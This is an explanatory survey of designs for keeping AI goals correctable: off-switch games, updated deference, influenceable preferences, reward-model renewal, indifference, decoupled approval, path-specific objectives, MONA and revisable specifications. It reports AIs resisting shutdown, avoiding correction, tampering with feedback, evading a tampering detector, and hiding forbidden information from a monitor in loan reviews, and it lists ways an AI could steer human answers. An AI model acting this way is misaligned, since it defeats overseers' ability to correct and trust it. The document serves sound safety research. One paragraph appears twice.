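In Carey's example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which of the two it is. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the AI believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. An AI with this error will always take the risky action, because both numbers are greater than 1. In half of those cases the result is −50, which lowers the average across all cases by 2.5. The person's instructions cannot make up for this,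 because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Adding a chance to shut the AI down before the loss occurs doesn't help. The faulty AI values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more, so it ignores the order to shut down.

The outcome improves if the programmers force the AI to shut down when ordered, whatever it believes. The person can order the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. A correctly programmed AI gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0 because it is shut down, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid receiving the shutdown order, the average is negative again.

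Carey considers two ways to stop the AI from avoiding the shutdown order. A large reward for shutting down would make even a correctly programmed AI try to shut down, so the AI would achieve nothing. Compensating the AI for exactly what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the order leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for example because the AI can reuse the shutdown button's hardware for something else.

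The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues can also miss an error. Suppose an AI's model treats two actions, one good and one harmful, as the same. When the person repeatedly chooses the good one, the AI predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test. It may then take the harmful action every time, treating it as the one she chose.

Live input is less useful if the AI treats it only as evidence, because an AI with a wrong model may misread it. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown mechanism that programmers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the AI's reasoning is wrong. The AI must also have no reason to remove or avoid this mechanism, and Carey leaves open how to ensure that.

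### An AI that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the AI learns about its goal only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, turned this into a general objection, which *updated deference* sets out.

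The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an example in which an AI thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and have no use for the other. In the example, people left to themselves would achieve 70% of what the AI could achieve if it knew which one they wanted.

| What the AI does | Expected share of the best result, by the AI's reckoning |
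|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% |
| Lets people switch it off | 70% |
| Avoids being switched off, finds out which they want, and makes that | 100% |

If the AI couldn't stay on and learn, it would let people switch it off. But it can, and it can gain more by doing so, so its uncertainty gives it no lasting reason to defer. An AI that expects to learn the answer later also has a reason to resist being switched off now.

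This would be harmless if people really wanted one of the two products. If they want neither, the AI will still learn that they prefer red to yellow, fill the world with red paperclips, and refuse to let anyone stop it.

*updated deference* argues that keeping the AI permanently unsure of the true goal conflicts with the reason for deferring. The AI gains by leaving a decision to people only if their actions reflect the true goal, but if they do, the AI can learn the goal by watching them.

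Some uncertainty may remain even so. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an AI which infers goals from a person's behaviour can remain unsure between two goals if every action that is best for one is also best for the other. For example, suppose x is the only best action for goal A, while x and y are equally good for goal B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and the person takes x, the probability of A rises only to

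1 / (1 + ½) = ⅔.

According to *updated deference*, this wouldn't make the AI defer. If the AI can't reduce its uncertainty any further, it will maximise the average over the remaining goals as though that average were a fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game, replied that a sensible AI would never rule out what people actually want, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it was still learning. If its final goal were only slightly wrong, people might get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action, so the AI should ask first unless observing is certain to be harmless.

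Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and that it may still be uncertain then. He expects every learning rule that anyone can currently write down to end up far from what people value. According to the blog post, the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's work partly supports Yudkowsky, because no amount of observed behaviour can correct a false assumption about how people's actions reflect their wishes.

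Another defender of Russell's approach accepts that such an AI might not let people switch it off, and compares it to parents who don't obey an angry toddler's wish that they were dead. An AI with billions of years ahead of it would lose little by spending a thousand years learning one more fact about what people want. But the defender concedes that a small error in how the AI interprets people might be catastrophic. The approach also needs an AI with explicit probabilities for different goals, whereas developers train today's systems without knowing what goals they acquire.

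Live input protects people from such an AI only while it is still learning from them. Once it expects to learn nothing more from them, its model of them is effectively fixed, and their objections no longer change what it does.

### Preferences that the AI can change

An AI may also change what a person wants while it is helping them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, include this in their mathematical model. They use θ for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action, a, can change θ as well as the state of the world, s. Someone in condition θ gives a step the value

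R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The same step can therefore be good by one version of a person and bad by another, and designers must decide which version counts.

In one example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob naturally dislikes them and values the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. In that state, Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, but once influenced, he would want it always to show them.

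If Bob's preferences at each moment count, the AI should maximise

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Showing him conspiracy theories at each of ten steps scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to using this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

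If only Bob's initial preferences count, θ₀ replaces θₜ at every step. A snapshot provides this objective, and Hibbard's proposal to judge the future by the preferences of people today uses the same idea. An AI with this objective will leave Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers take the snapshot, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, which stops him from returning to that state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

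Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. These four show the main difficulties:

| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does with Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then approves of everything it did | Successful manipulation justifies itself |
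| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | The AI preserves his initial mistakes |
| Every version of Bob, so that the AI influences him only if this is clearly desirable | Nothing | One version's objection can also rule out help that he needs |

A snapshot of a person's preferences doesn't remove the AI's incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. An AI that judges by his initial ambition would push him into it anyway and ignore his later objections. The AI can therefore gain by changing people in ways that satisfy the preferences in the snapshot.

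Making the AI plan only a short way ahead helps in some cases. An AI that planned only one step ahead would not show the natural Bob a conspiracy theory, because it would count the loss of 100 and none of the later gains. However, Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

We can't tell which influence is acceptable from the numbers alone. The same numbers that describe the conspiracy theories could describe a teacher who persuades Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then loves. Most people would object to the conspiracy theories and approve of the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing. They still hope that AIs could make acceptable compromises, as people do when they help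 one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Renewing the judge during training

Designers who train an AI on a reward model can keep that model fixed or collect new human judgements as the AI changes. A fixed model was trained on answers the AI gave earlier, so it becomes less reliable as the AI's answers change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this problem can persist even with unlimited data. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the AI's early answers may not best fit its later ones, so training may never reach the best result.

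Gao and colleagues used their over-optimisation formula to predict how much renewal would help. If developers divide the same amount of training into k rounds and fit a new reward model in each, the true reward should be

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k),

which is b × d × log k more than with one round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so four rounds gain twice as much as two, and doubling the gain again takes sixteen. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. Renewal also wouldn't remove errors already included in a, such as those from random noise in the scores.

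Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested renewing a reward model repeatedly. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, as in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers that a small language model gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model to score highly on it.

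Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, and the true reward rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, far better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample from every round. The old judgements were still useful, so it was better to add to them than to replace them.

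The language model's starting point in each round also mattered. Returning it to its original state was reliable but limited how far training could go. When it started from a state that earlier rounds had changed, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so a better judge doesn't necessarily undo what an AI learned from a worse one.

These experiments support renewing the reward model as a remedy for the problems search causes, but they don't test the other differences between living people and a fixed model. The model that stood in for people stayed the same throughout, and the AI couldn't influence it. If real people had changed their minds between rounds, keeping all the old comparisons might have done harm. If the AI had learned to mislead them, each new reward model would have been trained on the judgements of misled people.

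A reward model can be updated without involving people. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift from training a reward model once to improving it alongside the AI. The paper's own method is self-supervised, so the reward model learns from the AI's latest answers without people rating them. This keeps the reward model up to date with the AI's behavior, but it gives people no new opportunity to object.

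### Could an accurate prediction replace a committee?

Sophie Bridgers, who co-wrote an essay on combining human and AI judgement, debated with a critic online whether there would be any need to ask living people what they think if an AI could predict exactly what they would say.

Bridgers argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action isn't in line with human values. She accepted that people can be poor at explaining or applying their values, and suggested giving them help from AI and time to deliberate. For example, people could answer questions about their values, an AI could turn the answers into a set of rules, and the people could then criticise the rules while the AI pointed out contradictions in their criticisms.

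The critic agreed that information about human values has to come from people, but doubted that consulting them more carefully would be enough. People's conclusions can depend on which books they read or how someone worded an argument, and it isn't obvious which conclusion is accurate. The critic preferred an AI that learns an account of human values that doesn't depend on such accidents.

The critic agreed that information about human values has to come from people, but doubted that more careful consultation would be enough. People's conclusions can depend on which books they happened to read or how someone worded an argument, and it isn't obvious which conclusion is accurate. The critic preferred that an AI learn an account of human values that doesn't depend on such accidents.

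Bridgers asked in reply how anyone would know the AI had learned such an account of human values, or that its predictions were right. She accepted that people could be less involved if tests showed the AI was accurate, but expected them to keep checking because values change and systems drift. An AI might also behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

Checking the model's predictions could require many real meetings. If the predictions matched the committee's decisions in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen cases, designers could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1% for cases of that kind. The result would provide little evidence about unfamiliar cases, or about proposals that the AI had selected because it predicted approval.

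The critic's point about manipulation also depends on what the AI predicts. If it predicts how the committee would react to the AI's own misleading report, an accurate prediction will reproduce the effect of the manipulation. The AI could test a million versions of the report against its predictions and submit the one most likely to succeed. Predicting what the committee would decide after an independent investigation would be safer, but the AI would then have to predict what the investigators would find.

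## Can a design combine a fixed model with live correction?

Hybrid designs are meant to let people correct the goal without giving the AI a reason to manipulate them. The designs differ in who can change the human model, when they can change it, and what the AI gains by influencing the change.

### What people would have said

Counterfactual input gives the AI the goal that people would have given it if it had behaved in some harmless way that its designers chose beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process, ρ, into one of this kind. The designers pick a default policy, π. In each possible environment, μ, the probability that R is the right goal then becomes

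P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The sum averages what the original process would have learned from each history, h, that the default policy could produce in that environment. The formula doesn't include the AI's real actions, so the new process is uninfluenceable (its result depends only on facts outside the AI's control).

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on the child who asks a parent about a career. An AI moves around a grid of four squares by three. The father is one square west of its starting point and the mother is two squares east. The square to the north holds money, worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and the square to the south holds a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is. Every move costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits, and treats the two goals as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent's default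 policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. These are the true rewards, taking the mother's answer as correct:

| What the agents know beforehand | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Takes the money at once: 9.9 | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 |
| Both parents will say "doctor" | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 |
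| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the mother: 5.0 | Asks the father: 2.45 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer with certainty, but its goal changes only when it receives that answer. It therefore makes a pointless trip, which carries a penalty of 0.4.

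In the second case, it avoids both parents. As long as it hasn't asked, it values the money at half of 10, or 5, which leaves 4.9 after the penalty for one move. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would bring only 0.7.

In the third case, it asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to get 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its true average is therefore (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45.

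The counterfactual agent still talks to a parent when it doesn't know what the mother would say. It can learn from the conversation but can't use it to get an easier goal.

This experiment illustrates the definitions more than it tests them. Armstrong and colleagues scored both agents by the mother's answer, which is also what the counterfactual agent aims for, so the results can't show that she was the right person to ask. The agents also knew exactly which families were possible, whereas an AI at a hospital would have to work out what the staff would have said in a situation that never happened.

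The AI's behavior depends heavily on the default policy. In the gridworld where an AI collects rocks by mistake until it meets a user, Everitt and colleagues choose a default of going to the user and staying there. The AI can then predict that she would have corrected its settings under that default, so it collects diamonds. If the default had been to stand still, the AI would have predicted no correction and kept collecting rocks.

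### Corrections that nobody would have made

Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. Suppose the hospital AI introduces a rota that exhausts the night nurses, and the ethicist tells it to stop. Under the default policy, the AI would not have introduced the rota, so she would not have objected to it. Her objection therefore has no effect on the goal unless she would have said something else under that policy that also covers exhausted nurses. Corrections that respond to the AI's own actions are the most likely to be lost in this way.

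They suggest combining counterfactual input with a method in which an AI plans as though its objective will never change, and so has no reason to resist a change. In the combined design, the AI would plan as though its *learning process* will never change. If the counterfactual predictions cause trouble, people can replace that process with one that always returns the goal they have currently set.

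The people who can replace the process then have more authority than those whose remarks the AI treats as evidence. The AI gains nothing by influencing the replacement, because its plans ignore the possibility that the process will be replaced. For the same reason, it won't protect the controls from an intruder. Everitt and colleagues offered this as a design principle and did not test it on a trained system.

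### Learning a hidden goal from fallible people

In direct learning, the AI treats the intended goal as a hidden fact and people's statements as evidence about it, so it can respond to the ethicist's complaint about the rota. Anyone whose statements count as evidence can change the AI's estimate of the goal at any time. How much the estimate changes depends on how often the designers assume people are wrong.

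Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the ethicist cares most about short waiting times and a 20% chance that she cares most about fairness. She then says that fairness matters more. If the AI assumes that she misstates her own priorities with probability e, the new probability of fairness is

0.2(1 − e) / (0.2(1 − e) + 0.8e).

If e is 5%, this is about 83%, and the AI changes course. If e is 30%, it is about 37%, and the AI continues as before.

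Everitt and colleagues note that evidence the AI has tampered with doesn't fit the common assumption that people are approximately rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. If the AI makes this assumption and its selective report leads the ethicist to approve a bad plan, it will treat her approval as a sincere sign that the plan is good.

Counterfactual input doesn't require assuming an error rate. If people's answers have stable causes that work the same way in the real case and the imagined one, the AI can learn by observation how people respond and predict what they would have said. But those predictions include people's mistakes, whereas direct learning is at least meant to correct for them. Both methods can require a lot of computation, but they let the AI prepare for several goals that people might turn out to have, which may make it more careful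 about side effects.

### Making the AI indifferent to a change of goal

An AI that is still learning its goal may prefer not to find out what that goal is. Armstrong's (2015) *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* illustrates this with an example called "Cake or Death". In it, an AI thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first.

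Suppose the AI judges its future actions by its present values, so that each cake and each death is worth half a point. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, worth 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 for certain, so it chooses not to ask.

If the AI instead judges each future by the values it would have in that future, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so it asks. But this method fails if the AI knows that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the AI avoids asking, as the gridworld agent avoided both parents.

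Armstrong considers requiring that no action can change the AI's average forecast of how likely each goal is to be right. This isn't enough either. Suppose the AI can make three of one product or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it has to choose. It expects to make three of the easier one, worth 1.5. If someone then tells it that the harder one is right, it expects only 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid hearing this, although the message favours neither cake nor death. To prevent this, the forecast must also stay the same given any fact, h:

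E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h),

for every goal u and action a. This stricter condition would also rule out the chess trick described earlier, because once the AI knows which side it is playing, swapping the goals changes which goal it will have. Armstrong didn't know how to build an AI that meets the condition in general, and suspected that the condition might be too strict to be useful.

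He therefore proposed a more direct method, which compensates the AI for any change of goal. When people replace its present goal, u, with a new goal, v, it starts to maximise

v − E(v | the goal changes) + E(u | the goal stays the same),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The second term cancels what the AI expects to score under the new goal, and the third gives it what it would have expected under the old one. Suppose the hospital AI expects to score 10 under its present goal. If people give it a harder goal that it expects to achieve only to the value of 4, its expected total is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. If they give it an easy goal worth 30, the total is 30 − 30 + 10, which is also 10.

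Both expectations have to refer to events that could happen, so the instruction to change goals passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Armstrong proves that the AI will pursue u alone before the change and v alone afterwards, and will gain nothing by causing or preventing the change. The proof requires limits on how much utility the AI can produce. The AI is indifferent only to changes made in the way its program allows, so it may still resist others.

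This keeps the goal open to correction at any time, but the AI's indifference has unwelcome effects:

- The AI has no reason to look after the equipment that delivers the instruction, and may dismantle it for parts. It may also build other AIs that lack this equipment.
- It plans as though its goal will never change. If it can gain 5 now or 6 next year, it will wait for the 6, even if it knows that people will change its goal next month and that it will never collect either.
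- It will sacrifice any amount of value under the next goal for a tiny gain under the present one. An AI that will start to care about fairness tomorrow may ruin fairness today to save one minute of waiting time.

Indifference also gives the AI no reason to be honest. If the quickest report to write happens to mislead the ethicist about which goal to choose, the AI will still write it. Carey found a similar weakness in compensating an AI for shutting down. A small side benefit was enough to make the AI avoid the shutdown order.

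### Feedback on an action the AI did not take

All of these methods assume an AI that reasons with explicit goals and probabilities, which today's language models don't do in any form that designers can set. Decoupled approval is closer to ordinary training. It lets people give feedback throughout but separates that feedback from what the AI has just done.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method in which a supervisor rates single actions, taking their long-term consequences into account. At each step, the AI chooses two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the *rated* action more or less likely.

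Suppose the hospital AI can treat patients, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a hidden button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating the system records at that step. It currently does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved rating | Average recorded rating if the supervisor rates the action taken | Average recorded rating if she rates a separately chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats patients | 1 | 1 | 6 |
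| Presses the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With ordinary feedback, pressing the button gets the higher rating. With decoupled feedback, pressing it raises both actions' ratings equally, so treating patients stays one point ahead. Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the supervisor was asked about. With policy gradients, a common family of training methods, the average update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

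Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which an AI collects apples. The game stores feedback in the distance between two blocks, which the AI can push around. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that the AI can open, but collecting it ends the game. They counted it as tampering whenever the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

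| Training method | Games with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
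| Feedback that the AI can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from having the AI consider only the approval for its next action, before decoupling was added. This AI tampered when it came across the blocks by chance, but didn't look for them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by at least half. With policy gradients, the 6% that remained was no higher than the rate for an AI that couldn't alter its feedback, so much of it was probably accidental.

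The penalty for detected tampering shows the danger of relying on a fixed check. On new examples, the detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of games.

The approval in these tests came from a neural network that had learned the game from the true rewards, so the tests don't show how well people could provide that approval. A supervisor might also find it harder to rate an action the AI never takes, because she has to imagine the result.

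The assumption of equal effects is a greater problem for manipulation. Uesato and colleagues accept that it often fails in reality, and mention "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings. Persuasion often works this way. For example, a report that convinces the ethicist that short reports are best raises her rating of short reports, but not of everything the AI might do. Decoupled approval therefore protects her ratings less well from an argument than from a button.

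### Ignoring influence that passes through people

If an AI can raise its score by changing what people want, designers could calculate the score as though its actions had no such effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where a suitable reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

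If Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, the AI values an action a by

U(a, Z_ā).

This is the utility of taking a, calculated as though Z had developed as it would have done after ā.

In the simplest example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1. The short route is worth 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the AI could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short route as though the person will stay where they are, so it sees no benefit in pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent starts from their new position and takes the short route.

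The same would happen with people's preferences. The AI in effect takes a new snapshot of them before each decision, so if the ethicist changes her mind for her own reasons, it uses her new view in its next decision. But it never counts a change of mind as a benefit of its own actions.

Designers could set Z_ā by keeping the delicate part as it is now, using a rule for how it usually changes, or simulating a harmless default policy. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. A frozen model of someone's preferences keeps Z fixed, while counterfactual input lets Z change as it would have under a default policy. Decoupled approval uses the AI's own policy as the default, but draws a different action from it.

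The method removes an incentive to change people, but the AI may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who received good recommendations came back more often. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as something the recommender could fairly compete for. All three ways of filling in Z_ā reduced the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and no effect on loyalty. But interests still shifted, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens those tastes even if it has no incentive to.

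The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Stability is harder to prove than to refute with an example. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they also note that this would fail if the articles a user finds most interesting happened to be those that would radicalise them.

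Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects the method needs to separate. Designers have to add assumptions, or use a simulation good enough to show how people would have changed without the AI.

### Approval for one step at a time

An AI can also manipulate people gradually, for instance by making the ethicist more trusting this week so that she approves more of its plans next week. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that removes the reward for doing this.

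In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. With MONA, the AI learns to maximise only

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this action.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer *expects* the action to be later. She may consult experts or a prediction market, or spend weeks investigating, but she mustn't wait to see the action's results before rating it. The AI can therefore learn long-term plans only if the overseer foresees their benefits.

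Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later reward and approval. It gains nothing by making the ethicist more lenient next week, though it can still get a higher rating today by misleading her about today's plan.

MONA was tested in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. This held across ten training runs of each method.

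In another experiment, the same model reviewed loan applications. An applicant's nationality helped predict whether the loan would do well, but a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes in a form the monitor missed and then use it in the decision, while training with MONA did not.

The third was a gridworld in which an AI earned reward for moving a block in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to obstruct the camera and then collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent collected it once, as intended.

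MONA also worked when the overseer's foresight was imprecise, though better foresight gave better results. When her approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step tricks could return.

The language model experiments had only two steps, so they show that MONA can break a link between one step and the next, but not how it would perform over months of work. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent tricks that take a single step, including flattery. MONA also removes only the incentives that come from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired some other aim in training might still pursue a long plan.

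MONA may also make an AI less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An AI that learns only what its overseer can foresee would have no reason to learn such a move. This is a small loss if the alternative is a strategy that looks good because nobody understands what is wrong with it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for AIs with strongly superhuman abilities and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

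### Refreshing the snapshot on a schedule

Designers can also combine a fixed model with correction by setting rules for who does what and when. The simplest rule is to replace the snapshot with a newer one on set dates, using a procedure settled in advance. People can then correct the goal on those dates but not in between.

An AI's incentive to influence a refresh depends on how it treats future snapshots. If it aims for a high score under whichever snapshot is in force, it gains by making people easier to please before the next snapshot is taken. If it aims to satisfy the current snapshot indefinitely, it gains by getting people to repeat their old answers. An AI that ignores future changes to the snapshot, or that receives Armstrong's compensation, gains nothing by influencing the refresh.

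In the earlier hospital illustration, a judge with error rate p is worth 6 − 14p. Suppose a new snapshot is wrong 15% of the time and its error rate rises by two percentage points a year.

| Arrangement over ten years | Average error rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot, never refreshed | 25% | 2.5 |
| A refresh every two years | 17% | 3.6 |
| A refresh every two years, with manipulation adding ten points each time | 27% | 2.2 |

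On these invented numbers, regular refreshes are better than none unless the AI can influence them substantially. The refresh procedure therefore matters more than the frequency. Armstrong lists ways an AI that asks people questions could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, ask them when they are tired, use ambiguous words or pick hypothetical cases that tend to produce a particular reply. An AI should therefore not help choose the people, the date or the questions for a refresh.

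Designers could also collect the new judgements from people who have had no contact with the AI, or ask the same people twice, several months apart, so that the effect of any one conversation has time to fade. The wait helps less if the AI keeps talking to people during it, or changes the world they live in.

Keeping the old judgements alongside the new ones worked best in the repeated training of reward models. Keeping both makes a single manipulated refresh less harmful, but it also makes the model slower to reflect genuine changes of mind.

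### A snapshot that can only veto

Alternatively, living people could set the goal and approve plans, while a snapshot could only veto them. An AI that manipulated those people would still have to get its plan past the snapshot, which it can't persuade.

Suppose the ethicist, reading selective reports, is wrong about 30% of plans, the snapshot is wrong about 15%, and their errors are independent. As before, a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −20.

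| Who must approve | Average value if 60% of plans are good | Average value if 10% of plans are good |
|---|---|---|
| The ethicist only | 1.8 | −4.7 |
| The snapshot only | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| Both | 3.2 | −0.2 |

Requiring both approvals lets through 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5% of bad plans and 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% of good ones. The ethicist and the snapshot together do worse than the snapshot alone when most plans are good, because they reject too many good plans. But they prevent most of the damage when most plans are bad, as may be the case if the AI searches for plans that people overrate.

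The calculation overstates how many bad plans the veto would stop, because a snapshot of the same ethicist will share some of her mistakes, and the AI can search for plans that the snapshot overrates.

A veto turns the snapshot's errors into permanent prohibitions. A snapshot of a typical American from 1958 could block any plan that treated interracial marriages as equal to others, whatever living people wanted. This is still less dangerous than letting the snapshot choose the goal, because a veto can't start a bad plan. Designers could limit the veto to a few kinds of action that people are very unlikely to change their minds about, such as killing patients, or let it expire unless people renew it. If living people can override the veto, the AI has a reason to persuade them to do so.

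### Revising a written specification

In the design closest to current practice, a developer writes a description of how its model should behave, trains the model to follow it, studies the result, and revises the description before training the next model. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are such descriptions, and both companies have published revised versions.

A written specification needs an interpreter before anyone can query it as a human model. During training, people or other AI systems fill this role by deciding whether an answer follows the text. The text and its interpreter together make up the human model, so an AI can exploit the interpreter's mistakes even if the wording is perfect, and revising the text won't correct them.

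The company's staff decide on revisions between training runs, so they have time to check evidence, disagree and consult whomever they choose, including outsiders. A model's own training does not reward it for a change that applies only to its successor, so that training gives it little direct incentive to influence the revision. The conditions resemble those of a scheduled refresh, except that people can read what they are changing and argue about individual sentences.

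But the model can still influence its successor's goal. Staff judge the old text partly by how the model behaves, what its users say and, increasingly, what the model itself writes. If they ask it to summarise complaints or draft new wording, its habits may pass into the next version without anyone noticing. A model that cared about the present text could also use this influence to protect that text, like the gridworld agent that avoided the user who would have corrected it.

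The other weakness is delay. If a harmful pattern appears after release, revising the document helps only once the developer has trained a model on the new version. Until then, the developer needs another remedy, such as withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Withdrawal works only if people can remove a model from use, whatever goal the document gave it.

### What each hybrid protects and gives up

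| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input | The goal, from anything the AI does to the people it learns from | Corrections that people would make only after seeing what the AI does |
| Counterfactual input with a replaceable learning process | The same, and people's power to replace the process if it goes wrong | Any reason for the AI to guard the process from intruders |
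| Direct learning | The true goal, which the AI can't alter | Reliable obedience, since a wrong assumption about human error can make the AI dismiss a real correction |
| Indifference | People's ability to change the goal at any time | Any concern for the next goal, or for the equipment that delivers it |
| Decoupled approval | Feedback, from tampering that raises all ratings equally | Protection from persuasion that favours particular actions, and the ease of rating what the AI really did |
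| Path-specific objectives | People's preferences, from deliberate influence | Protection from side effects, which can change people just as much |
| MONA | Later judgements, from plans that build up influence over several steps | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and protection from tricks that take one step |
| Scheduled refreshes | The goal between refreshes | Quick correction, and protection if the AI can influence the people who supply the next snapshot |
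| A snapshot with a veto | People, from plans that they approve only because the AI misled them | Good plans that the snapshot wrongly blocks |
| A revised written specification | Time for people to examine and debate each change | Correction of the model already in use, and certainty about how the interpreter reads the text |
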